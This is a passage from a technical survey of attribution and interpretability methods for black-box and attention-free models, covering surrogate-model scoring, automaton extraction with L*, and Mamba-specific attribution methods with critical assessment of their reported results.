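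Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models match sequences against natural DNA and do not understand how genes work. This may be too strong, because if a model already treats a working gene as almost random, the probability it assigns to that gene can fall only slightly, whatever the model has learned about genes. The two best models, Evo 2 and GENERanno, also did well on all five datasets.

The test moved whole parts of genes and measured the probability of the entire sequence, so it does not directly show that dependency maps fail on artificial DNA. But the maps are computed from the same probabilities. Before relying on a map of a designed sequence, a user can compare its log-likelihood with those of natural sequences of the same length. If the designed sequence's log-likelihood is much lower, the map needs support from laboratory measurements on similar designs.

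## Using a second model in place of the black box

Explaining one long input with SPEX takes tens of thousands of queries, and a text-only service can require hundreds of calls for each word a user tests. Leave-one-out needs far fewer queries, but the model must process nearly the whole context for each one, so explaining a context of 100 sentences takes about 100 times as much computation as processing it once.

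Using a stand-in model for most or all of these queries reduces the number sent to the black box. The stand-in can be an existing open model, a network trained on the black box's outputs, or a small automaton that imitates the black box's classifications. The explanation is reliable only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like the black box.

### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open model

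*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once to get its answer to the original prompt. It then masks different parts of the prompt and uses a smaller open model to compute how probable that answer is given each masked version. A linear fit like LIME's turns the changes in probability into scores for the parts of the prompt. This makes it possible to score a fixed answer even when the closed service returns only text.

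The fit uses the same weighting formula as gSMILE, with σ set to the median distance from the original prompt. The distance is a faster variant of the Word Mover's Distance that matches each word to its nearest counterpart in the other text. RoPE-LIME computes it from embeddings that encode a token's position as a rotation (rotary positional embeddings, or RoPE), which should make the distance less sensitive to shifts in position.

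The score of part i is the size of its coefficient as a share of the total:

a_i = |β_i| / Σ_j |β_j|

Coefficients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 become scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sign disappears, so a sentence that made the answer less probable can score as high as one that supported it.

To compare RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and marked the five most influential words in each. The closed model was GPT-4o mini and the open one was Qwen-8B. Both methods used 60 versions of each question. RoPE-LIME scored an F1 of 0.51, and gSMILE scored 0.37. F1 measures the overlap between the words a method picks and the marked words, so if two of the five words it picks are marked, its F1 is 0.4.

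The AUC was 0.56 for RoPE-LIME and 0.43 for gSMILE, where 0.5 is chance. gSMILE had scored 0.84 to 0.88 on a similar measure when its own developers marked the words. The prompts and models were different, but such a large drop is a reason to distrust small sets of hand-marked words.

Picov and Goru also tested RoPE-LIME on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the sentences that support each answer. The table compares the F1 scores of RoPE-LIME and leave-one-out.

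| Sentences in the prompt | Prompts | RoPE-LIME | Leave-one-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.079 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.652 | 0.476 | 0.176 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.244 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.455 | 0.272 | 0.183 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.694 | 0.298 | 0.396 |

The differences are probably overestimated, because Picov and Goru chose the best sampling settings for each row on the same prompts they used for the reported results. In the last row, the second-best setting reached only 0.476.

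The methods also had different query budgets. Picov and Goru say the number of versions grows logarithmically, but their formula is c · log K, and in most of the best settings c equals the number of sentences. With natural logarithms, the best setting for 9 to 11 sentences gives 11 × ln(2√11), or about 21 versions of an 11-sentence prompt, compared with 12 for leave-one-out.

### Does a small model score like a large one?

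When both models are open, researchers can measure how well a small one substitutes for a large one. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) computes leave-one-out scores for answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using both that model and smaller Llama models. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's scores. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 with roughly one-seventieth of the computation.

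A more careful variant uses the small model only to discard sentences and the large one to score the rest. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores. Like MExGen, AttriBoT can also score larger units first, here paragraphs before sentences. It can also reuse the stored computation for the text before a deleted sentence. Together these shortcuts made the process more than 300 times faster. The reuse relies on a Transformer's stored keys and values, but the owner of a recurrent model could instead save its state at each sentence boundary.

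These correlations only weakly support RoPE-LIME, because the small and large Llama models come from one family, with similar designs and training data, whereas Qwen-8B and GPT-4o mini come from different companies. Picov and Goru did not check whether GPT-4o mini's answers depend on the words that Qwen-8B's scores pick out.

Suppose GPT-4o mini learned in training that Beyoncé was born in Houston, while Qwen-8B has to get this from the passage. RoPE-LIME would then give the passage a high score, although GPT-4o mini would have given the same answer without it. The scores describe how the open model uses the input to predict the answer, which may not be how the closed model produced it.

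A stand-in can agree well with human annotations and still misrepresent the model it replaces, because the annotations show what people consider important. On HotpotQA, for example, AttriBoT's shortcuts agreed better with human annotations than with the large model's own scores. A better test is to query the closed model a few more times, first with the top-ranked sentences deleted and then with random ones deleted, and compare how much its output changes.

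### Training an interpreter on the model's answers

ESCI needs no probabilities from the black box or a substitute. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train it on 20,000 prompts and the black box's answers. An existing encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and training then has two stages.

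The first stage trains an energy model, a network that gives each pair of prompt and answer a number E. The number should be low for real pairs and high for wrong ones. Training minimizes

loss = −ln[ exp(−E/τ) / (exp(−E/τ) + Σ exp(−E′/τ)) ]

where E is the energy of the real pair, the sum covers the energies E′ of the wrong pairs, and τ is 0.1. If the real pair has an energy of 0.2 and a single wrong pair has 0.4, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both have the same energy, the loss is 0.69.

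Some wrong pairs combine a prompt with an answer from a person or another language model, which trains the energy model to recognize the black box's style. Others combine parts of a prompt with parts of the answer to a different prompt, which trains the energy model to recognize sentences that belong together. Rezaee and colleagues tested the energy model on 500 cases in which it had to choose between a sentence's true source and a distractor on the same topic. It chose correctly in 57.2% of cases when trained only on style, 84.2% when trained only on matching parts, and 95.4% when trained on both. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test cases, so the results show that the energy model can match related sentences, not that it can identify which sentences the black box used.

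The second stage trains the interpreter, a network that gives every prompt sentence a value m_i between 0 and 1 for its influence on a chosen answer sentence. Its loss is

E(selected sentences, answer sentence) − E(remaining sentences, answer sentence) + 0.005 · Σ m_i

The selected sentences should fit the answer sentence well and the rest should fit it badly, while the last term discourages large selections. Periodically, the training software also queries the black box with only the selected sentences and updates the energy model on the new answers.

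Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the black box, but the trained interpreter then explains answers without any more. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI saves queries after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 per prompt. This comparison favours ESCI, since leave-one-out needs only 16 queries for a prompt of 15 sentences and would take 1,250 such prompts to reach 20,000. A user also has to train ESCI again for a new black box, and probably for a new type of task.

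### How faithful the interpreter is

To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues turned Wikipedia fact boxes into prompts of about 15 short sentences and had two language models write biographies from them. For one sentence of each biography, they gave the model only the facts an explanation method had selected, then only the remaining facts. They scored how well each new text preserved the sentence and subtracted the second score from the first. For Llama 3.1 8B, ESCI scored 0.620 with the selected facts and 0.512 with the rest, a difference of 0.108.

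The table gives the gaps for three measures: whether the new text implies the original sentence, how similar its closest sentence is to the original, and how probable the original sentence is after the reduced prompt. Larger gaps are better. The language models in the last four rows were just asked to rate the importance of each fact.

| Method | Implied: Llama | Implied: Gemma | Similarity: Llama | Similarity: Gemma | Probability: Llama | Probability: Gemma |
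|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 | −0.180 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 | 0.289 | −0.015 | −0.065 | −0.056 | 0.014 |
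| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.143 | −0.099 | −0.074 | −0.147 | −0.077 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.050 | 0.168 | −0.010 | 0.029 | −0.064 | 0.006 |

LIME beat ESCI in every column, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash by a small margin. String matching, which only looks for shared words and names, beat ESCI on similarity and probability. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to verbatim wording and treat implication as the main measure. That is reasonable for biographies that repeat facts from the prompt, but LIME leads on implication too.

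They also say that ESCI did better than the models' explanations of their own output. This holds for Llama, but on implication Gemma's ratings of its own prompts had a gap of 0.289, the highest of any method on that measure. When methods could use log-probabilities, plain leave-one-out reached 0.123 and LIME 0.149 on implication with Llama, both better than ESCI.

Another weakness of the test is that the gap partly depends on how many facts a method selects. A method that selected every fact would produce a large gap without identifying which facts matter, because the model would get the full prompt in one condition and no facts in the other. The published tables don't include the number of facts selected.

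The Gemma results also need checking. For all eight methods, both probability scores behind the gap differ between Llama and Gemma by a round number. String matching, for example, goes from 0.922 on Llama to 0.972 on Gemma with the selected facts, and from 0.197 to 0.247 with the rest. On implication, the scores of ESCI, LIME, string matching and Gemini all rise by exactly 0.180 with the selected facts and 0.060 with the rest. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is safer not to count Gemma as a second test until there is an explanation.

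Rezaee and colleagues also found that ESCI's top fact was among leave-one-out's top two in 58% of cases, but leave-one-out's top fact was among ESCI's top two in only 26%. By the same measure, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, agreed with leave-one-out in 12% to 13% of cases. With 15 facts, random guessing would agree about 13% of the time.

The scores can differ sharply even for short prompts. One prompt consisted of a question about why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", followed by the instruction "Explain like I'm five". ESCI gave the instruction a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18, while Gemini gave them 0.20 and 0.80. Either could be right, since the answer's childlike wording depends on the instruction and its subject depends on the question. Deleting each sentence in turn and regenerating the answer would have shown which had more effect.

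### Learning an automaton from queries

For a model that accepts or rejects sequences, a second model, such as a finite automaton, can imitate its decisions on all inputs instead of explaining one output. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each symbol it reads moves it to a state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence.

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton from two types of query. A membership query checks whether the model accepts a particular string, which takes one ordinary run of the model. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the model on every possible string. If the two disagree, the reply includes a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

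Suppose a model reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a", "aa" and "ab". The simplest automaton that fits has two states and accepts only strings with no a's. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the model accepts.

L* can now distinguish "a" from "aa". Adding another "a" produces an accepted string from "aa" but not from "a", so the two must lead to different states. The new automaton has three states, for remainders of 0, 1 and 2, and matches the model exactly.

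L* finds the smallest finite automaton that reproduces all the answers, if one exists, and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of steps grows only polynomially. But an equivalence query about a neural network can't be answered directly, because there are infinitely many strings to compare.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a network's recurrent states to check whether an automaton learned with the L* algorithm matches the network. They group similar states into regions, which produces a second, rough automaton, and compare it with the one from L*. If the two automata classify a string differently, the network's classification shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the software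 splits one of the regions and compares again.

This method found strings that networks misclassified despite 100% accuracy on their training and test data. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. It works on LSTMs and GRUs but needs access to their internal states, so it is not a black-box method.

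### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine proposed an alternative in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*. Their algorithm learns an automaton that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it differs from the network on only a small share of strings. The algorithm approximates the equivalence query by comparing the automaton and the network on random strings, which takes only ordinary queries.

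da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the sample size for the i-th check as

n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of accepting a worse automaton. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the first check takes 100 × (3.00 + 0.69), or 369 strings. An automaton that is wrong on more than 1% of strings would pass with a probability of at most 0.99^369, or about 0.025. Each later check allows half the risk of the previous one, so the total stays below 0.05. The second check therefore takes 439 strings and the tenth takes 993.

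The 1% refers to the distribution of the random strings, which may differ from that of the inputs people send. Suppose the network treats strings that begin with ten a's differently from all others. Only one random string in 1,024 begins that way, so a sample of 369 has about a 30% chance of including one. The process may also never finish if no finite automaton reproduces the network's behaviour, so the user has to limit the automaton's size or the running time.

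A user who cares about one requirement can get a firmer answer. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) learns an automaton for the strings on which a network breaks a given rule. Any such strings the method returns prove that the network breaks the rule, and the automaton describes where. If it returns none, the conclusion that the network follows the rule is only probable.

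### Models that need more than a finite automaton

Finite automata cannot check whether brackets match when nesting can be arbitrarily deep, because that requires counting without limit and they have a fixed number of states. Da Silva and Yovine therefore learn grammars for nested sequences. An earlier method learned such grammars from recurrent networks by searching the networks' internal states. Da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with random sampling, so their method needs only the model's accept-or-reject outputs and also works on Transformers.

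Da Silva and Yovine's test on a Transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets shows how a learned grammar can mislead. The earlier method treats every unbalanced string as rejected without running the model on it. Under this assumption, the learner recovered the exact bracket grammar in 136 membership queries, which suggested that the Transformer had mastered the task. But when they ran the Transformer on the unbalanced strings that came up during learning, it accepted 33 of 78.

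When the learner was allowed to use these verdicts, it made 12,001 queries with unbalanced strings, and the Transformer accepted 9,535 of them. This shows that the neat grammar described the Transformer's behaviour only on balanced strings. Because the learner chose which strings to try, the counts don't estimate how often the Transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general.

Other researchers have extended automata to models that output numbers. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2019) approximates recurrent networks trained on 48 artificial datasets and two real ones, and reports a close match. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) learns probabilistic automata from language models, and treats two contexts as equivalent if the model's predictions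 after them are similar enough.

The sampling methods use only inputs and outputs, so they would also run on Mamba or on a closed service, but a large vocabulary can make them impractical. L* has to find out where each state leads for each symbol. An automaton with ten states has 40 such transitions if the symbols are the four DNA letters, and 2 million if they are the 200,000 tokens of a large language model.

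## Comparison with methods that read the model's internals

Someone who has the weights of an attention-free model can compute gradients, read the memory after every token and trace each input through the layers. Someone limited to queries is at a disadvantage only if these internal methods explain the model better or more efficiently than queries do.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Between 2018 and 2020, several studies tested explanation methods on tasks where the important inputs were known in advance or marked by people. They used small LSTMs, convolutional networks and early Transformers, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But some compared internal methods directly with perturbation, unlike the newer Mamba papers described below.

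*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested explanation methods on documents made by joining fragments of unrelated newsgroup posts or Yelp reviews. If a classifier labels such a document as Middle East politics, the word that mattered most should come from a fragment of that newsgroup, so a method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from one. The classifiers were a GRU, an LSTM, a convolutional network and two networks that combined convolution and recurrence.

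Poerner and colleagues preferred this test to human judgment, which measures only plausibility. The surname "Kolstad", for example, appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, but the human annotator did not mark it.

LIMSSE, a black-box variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed, performed best. Its changed inputs are 3,000 random snippets of one to six consecutive words. Short snippets suit this task because a few words often reveal the topic. One version of LIMSSE needs only the model's predicted class.

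LIMSSE methods are less suited to explaining predictions about grammar. In another test, models predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the correct explanation was the subject of the sentence. For "the link provided by the editor above", one version of LIMSSE chose "editor" instead of "link". It can easily make this mistake because a snippet containing only "the editor" also calls for a singular verb.

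The most consistent methods across both tests were DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which need the weights. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) · R_j

Here a_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is its weight in unit j, and R is the relevance each unit receives. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and its value of 5 is the sum of contributions of 8 and −3, its inputs receive relevances of 8 and −3. DeepLIFT works similarly but explains the difference between the model's output and its output on a reference input.

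In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues tested explanations on arithmetic, where the correct scores are known exactly. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers hidden among others in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract them. The table gives average results from the follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), for occlusion, which sets one time step to zero.

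| Task | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of the scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Perfect result for subtraction | 1.00 | −1.00 | 100% |

The test sequences had 13 or 14 steps, so scoring every step equally would have given the two numbers about 15% of the total score. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which requires access to the model's weights, worked on both tasks.

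The follow-up points out that a network can add numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract it has to track which came first. Occluding inputs with zeros may also have caused trouble. The numbers in the addition task lay on both sides of zero, but those in the subtraction task were all between 0.5 and 1, so a zero was off-distribution. Occluding with a number from that range instead would help separate the two explanations.

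The internal methods also had problems. One version of LRP assigns all relevance to the content of the memory and none to the gates. It did well with one memory cell but worse with more, possibly because the larger networks also used their gates to store the numbers.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared explanation methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer, using sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets in which people had marked the important words. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), a thesis that includes the study, reports that gradient methods always came first or second and that occlusion did worst overall. Part of the evaluation measured agreement with the marked words, which tests plausibility. Agreement was always higher for the Transformer, the most accurate of the three models, so it partly reflected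 the quality of the model.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested explanation methods on artificial time series whose informative values were known. It measured precision, the share of highlighted values that were informative, and recall, the share of informative values that were highlighted. In general, no method reliably found the informative values on recurrent networks, convolutional networks or Transformers, mainly because the methods did not separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature. Scoring each time step first, and then the features within it, helped substantially.

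These results do not suggest that networks without attention are harder to explain. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later used the time-series benchmark on four architectures and found that Transformers had the worst interpretability. In the text study, explanations of the convolutional network scored highest on two of the three datasets, followed by those of the LSTM.

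### Unrolling Mamba's memory

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf derived the attention-like matrices mentioned at the start by working backwards through Mamba's update, as in the earlier calculation for "not". The weight of token s in the output at position t is

α(t, s) = C_t · A_t · A_(t−1) · … · A_(s+1) · B_s

where C_t turns the state into the output. Take the version of "not very good" in which A_t falls to 0.1 at "good", with B_t and C_t at 1. The weights at the last position are 0.09, 0.1 and 1. Multiplied by the values −3, 0 and 2, they give contributions of −0.27, 0 and 2, which add up to the final state of 1.73.

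Unlike attention weights, the values in these matrices do not add up to 1. There are also about a thousand times as many matrices as in a Transformer, because every channel of every layer has its own. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) calculated that the matrices for 16 frames of video would take 56 GB for one block of their model and 1.3 TB for all of it. Shirali and Narasimhan averaged their matrices over all heads and layers, which makes them readable but hides any differences between layers.

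A more serious limitation is that the matrix takes the retention factors A_t as given. In the example, "good" contributes 2 through its own value, but it also erases most of the contribution from "not". Replacing "good" with a neutral token (value 0, A_t = 0.9) lowers the final state from 1.73 to −2.43. The full effect of "good" is therefore 4.16, and the hidden attention shows less than half of it.

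MambaLRP, which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published in 2024, adapts LRP to Mamba. When relevance reaches the state, the share that passes to the previous state is

R(h_(t−1)) = ( A_t h_(t−1) / h_t ) · R(h_t)

MambaLRP also treats the input-dependent coefficients as constants, as Kakati and Puhan (2026) explain in *MambaLIFT*. It therefore gives the same −0.27, 0 and 2 in the example. In a full network, it differs from hidden attention because it follows the relevance of one chosen output back through every layer.

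LaTIM, by Hugo Pitorro and Marcos Treviso (2025), works forwards and splits each position's output into vectors, one for each token that contributed to it:

y_t = Σ_s T(t, s)

T(t, s) is what token s adds to position t. One variant for language models measures how much each input token contributes to the raw score of a chosen output token. That makes it the closest internal counterpart to the scores leave-one-out or LIME would give for a Mamba language model.

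### X-VMamba and potential influence

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, borrow the idea of controllability from control theory and measure how strongly each input can steer the model's state. They designed the method for image classifiers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. Their initial formula measured each patch's influence on the final state. Because old inputs fade, the heatmaps lit up only the corners of the image, where the scans start and end. Because the classifier averages the outputs at all positions, they switched to adding up the influence on all of them. In the notation used here, the score is

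influence(k) = |C_k B_k| + Σ_(j>k) |C_j · A_j · … · A_(k+1) · B_k|

In the example, "not" scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 1.99, "very" scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and "good" scores 1. The formula leaves out the input's value, so "very" scores higher than "good" even though the value of "very" is zero. The score measures how much a token at that position could have contributed, given the coefficients, rather than how much the actual token did.

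A faster version replaces the sum with C² B² / (1 − A²), which uses only the token's own coefficients. This gives "very" 5.3 and "good" 1.0. "Good" scores lower because its A is small, even though it erased the memory and flipped the verdict. Mabrok and Zafari evaluated only the slower version.

### MambaLIFT and the effect of erasing

MambaLIFT gives the retention factors a share of the credit. It builds on DeepLIFT and explains the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a reference. When two numbers a and b are multiplied, and both differ from their reference values a₀ and b₀, their shares are

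R_a = b₀ Δa + ½ Δa Δb

R_b = a₀ Δb + ½ Δa Δb

where Δ is the difference from the reference. The last term is an interaction, and each factor gets half of it.

Suppose every reference token has a value of 0 and a retention factor A_t of 0.9. Just before "good", the state is −2.7, compared with 0 in the reference, and "good" has a retention factor of 0.1. The interaction between these two differences is −0.8 × (−2.7) = 2.16, which is split equally between the old content and the retention factor. The old content gets 0.9 × (−2.7) + 1.08 = −1.35, and the retention factor gets 1.08. Since the model computes that factor from "good", the word's total is its value of 2 plus 1.08, or 3.08.

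| Method | Access needed | "not" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention times value, or MambaLRP | Internal values | −0.27 | 0 | 2.00 |
| X-VMamba | Internal values | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| MambaLIFT | Internal values | −1.35 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Leave-one-out with the neutral token | Outputs | −0.27 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Shapley values with the neutral token | Outputs | −1.35 | 0 | 3.08 |

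MambaLIFT and Shapley values agree here because MambaLIFT's rule for a product of two factors is the Shapley rule. Kakati and Puhan stress that this holds only for a single product, and that MambaLIFT's explanation of a whole network is not a Shapley attribution. Still, someone without access to the model's internals can detect an erased memory by replacing tokens, even without knowing that the model has a memory, while two of the internal methods miss it.

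### Deletion tests on Mamba models

The internal methods for Mamba have no answer key like the one in the arithmetic test. Their developers judge them mainly with deletion tests like the one for MExGen, which also perturb the input. The tester removes parts of the input in order of score, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. A larger gap between the areas under the two output curves means the method ranked the parts better.

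Kakati and Puhan ran this test on 1,000 images with two sizes of VMamba, a classifier that scans image patches in four directions. They replaced the removed pixels with the average colour.

| Method | Gap, smaller VMamba | Gap, larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, noise as reference | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Integrated gradients, average colour as reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
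| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP depended on what replaced the original pixels. With average colour, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage was 0.22 to 0.35 on the smaller model and 0.03 to 0.16 on the larger one. With blurred pixels, the intervals were 0.00 to 0.12 and −0.03 to 0.09, and Kakati and Puhan do not claim that MambaLIFT is better in this case. They had used separate images to choose the settings for both methods that gave the best results with average colour.

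The reference a method uses matters at least as much. Changing the reference from the average colour to noise improved integrated gradients about sixfold on the smaller model. MambaLIFT's maps for other references had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.39 with its map for the average colour. People with access to the weights therefore still have to choose what to compare the input with, as people without access do when they replace a word.

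READ, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, explains VideoMamba, a video classifier that bases its decision on a single position in the sequence. It needs only the contributions to that position, so it avoids storing the full matrices. In simplified form, one channel of one block gives token s the score

score(s) = g · z · C · A_last · … · A_(s+1) · B_s · x_s

Here z is a gate that scales the layer's output, and g measures how strongly the chosen class responds to this channel. READ takes C and z at the deciding position, adds the scores over channels and blocks, and corrects for the short convolution before the update. The split is exact within a block, but READ only approximates what later blocks do with the result.

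In deletion tests on the small VideoMamba, READ ranked whole frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets (for example, 0.298 against 0.253 on instructional videos from COIN), but MambaLRP ranked regions within frames better on all three. On the medium model, READ needs 0.06 GB of memory, compared with 7 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

MambaLRP seems to be biased towards the start of a video. One of VideoMamba's scans runs backwards, so the opening frame comes just before the position that determines the prediction, and the model retains more of it than of other frames. In 300 clips from the Kinetics-400 dataset, MambaLRP gave the opening frame the highest score 67% of the time, and READ did so 28% of the time. Chance would be about 6%. Even on clips of pure noise made for another dataset, MambaLRP's frame scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the frame number. Some of this preference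 may be faithful, given how much of the opening frame the model retains. Replacing that frame would show how much it matters.

READ's results also depended on how tokens were removed. On Kinetics-400, a weaker setting for one of its corrections improved the ranking of regions when average values replaced the removed tokens, but made it significantly worse when those tokens were left out of the scan. This may be partly because leaving tokens out shortens the sequence.

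Neither paper compares its method with occlusion, LIME or Shapley sampling, so the results do not show that reading Mamba's internals gives more faithful scores than querying the model does. The advantage in speed is clearer. On VMamba, MambaLRP takes about as long as five ordinary runs of the model, whereas leave-one-out needs 1,001 runs for 1,000 tokens. MambaLIFT is an exception, taking 3.2 seconds per image on the smaller model, as long as about 260 ordinary runs, although Kakati and Puhan used slower high-precision arithmetic for it.

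### Interventions on the model's parts

Mabrok and Zafari argue that perturbation by masking inputs is a heuristic without theoretical grounding, that it takes one run per token, and that it reconstructs what the model did afterwards instead of measuring the computation. They call their own scores "faithful by construction" because an input that strongly controls the state must strongly influence the output if the output depends on that part of the state.

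The objection about computation is fair, but the claim of faithfulness doesn't follow. The scores stop at the output of one layer, and later layers may not use that output. Mabrok and Zafari make this same criticism of attention weights. The formula also doesn't include the class, so it gives the same map for explaining why the model predicted melanoma as for explaining why it didn't. Their experiments on mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells present heatmaps and score distributions but don't test whether changing a high-scoring patch changes the diagnosis.

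Trędowicz and colleagues intervened on the internals of VideoMamba. They ran the model on one video while holding some internal values at those from another video, and checked which video's class it predicted. When only the gates z came from the other video, the prediction matched that video's class in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When the step size, B and C came from the other video instead, it matched in at most 2% of pairs. These three values control what the memory keeps and how the model reads it. The study used only 40 pairs per dataset and makes no claim about Mamba in general. But the gates, which mattered most for the predicted class in this model, do not appear in X-VMamba's formula.

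Kakati and Puhan ran a similar check on MambaLIFT. Its scores add up to the change in output almost to the limit of the computer's precision. MambaLRP's scores missed their target by a median of 31% on the smaller VMamba, partly because constants inside the layers absorb some of the relevance. To test whether exact sums guarantee faithfulness, we can compare MambaLIFT's score for a component with what happens when that component returns to its reference value. The table shows this comparison for the memory carried between steps, on 250 images.

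| Reference | Share of the output difference credited to memory | Effect of removing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30% | Class score rises by 29% of the difference |
| Average colour | 10% | Class score rises by 25% of the difference |
| Blur | 56% | Class score falls by 15% of the difference |

With two of the three references, the memory seemed to support the predicted class, but removing it made the model favour that class more. For single blocks, the correlation between a component's score and the effect of resetting it was 0.29 to 0.39 for the content written to memory, and slightly negative for the coefficients that control the memory, taken together.

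The "not very good" example shows that scores can have an exact sum and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. MambaLIFT gives the retention factor at "good" a score of 1.08, but resetting the factor to 0.9 moves the final state from 1.73 to −0.43, a change of 2.16, or twice the score. As with the Shapley values for "not bad", the score includes half of the interaction, while the intervention removes all of it. Any single set of additive scores is limited in this way. The example concerns scores for the model's components, and scores for pixels may predict better, as the deletion tests suggest.

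### Comparisons across architectures

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of convolutional networks, vision Transformers and Vision Mamba with eye-tracking records of where people looked. The images were chest X-rays and photographs of birds and faces. Mamba's maps matched human gaze well on the medical images but diverged from it on natural images. Agreement with gaze is a test of plausibility. Each architecture also had its own explanation method, with MambaLRP used only for Mamba, so the differences could come from the methods as much as from the models.

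None of these studies applies the same black-box method to a Transformer and an attention-free language model of the same size, trained on the same text. Such a comparison would show whether leave-one-out, LIME or Shapley values become less faithful when a model stores earlier text in a fixed-size state. Researchers could plant a fact in each prompt, so that the right answer is known, and vary how far back it appears. Running LaTIM on the attention-free model and gradient methods on both models would also show how much faithfulness is lost without access to the internals.

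## What queries from outside cannot establish

Better methods and more queries would reduce many of the errors described so far. Some questions would stay open even with perfect measurements, either because the outputs do not contain the answer or because finding it would take more queries than anyone could make.

### Same outputs, different computation

Suppose two programs read strings of 20 zeros and ones and output 1 if the number of ones is odd. One keeps a single bit and flips it at every 1. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 1,048,576 possible strings. Both give the same answer to every query, so leave-one-out, Shapley values and every other method that uses only outputs will produce the same scores for both. L* would return the same two-state automaton for both, although the table does no counting.

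This argument assumes that the two models agree on every input the user can send, which is rarely true of trained models. The counter also works on strings of 21 symbols, for which the table has no entry, so the user could tell them apart by sending one longer string. A model's size also rules out some mechanisms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, far too many to store, so a language model can't be just a lookup table. It could still look up memorized answers to common inputs and compute the rest.

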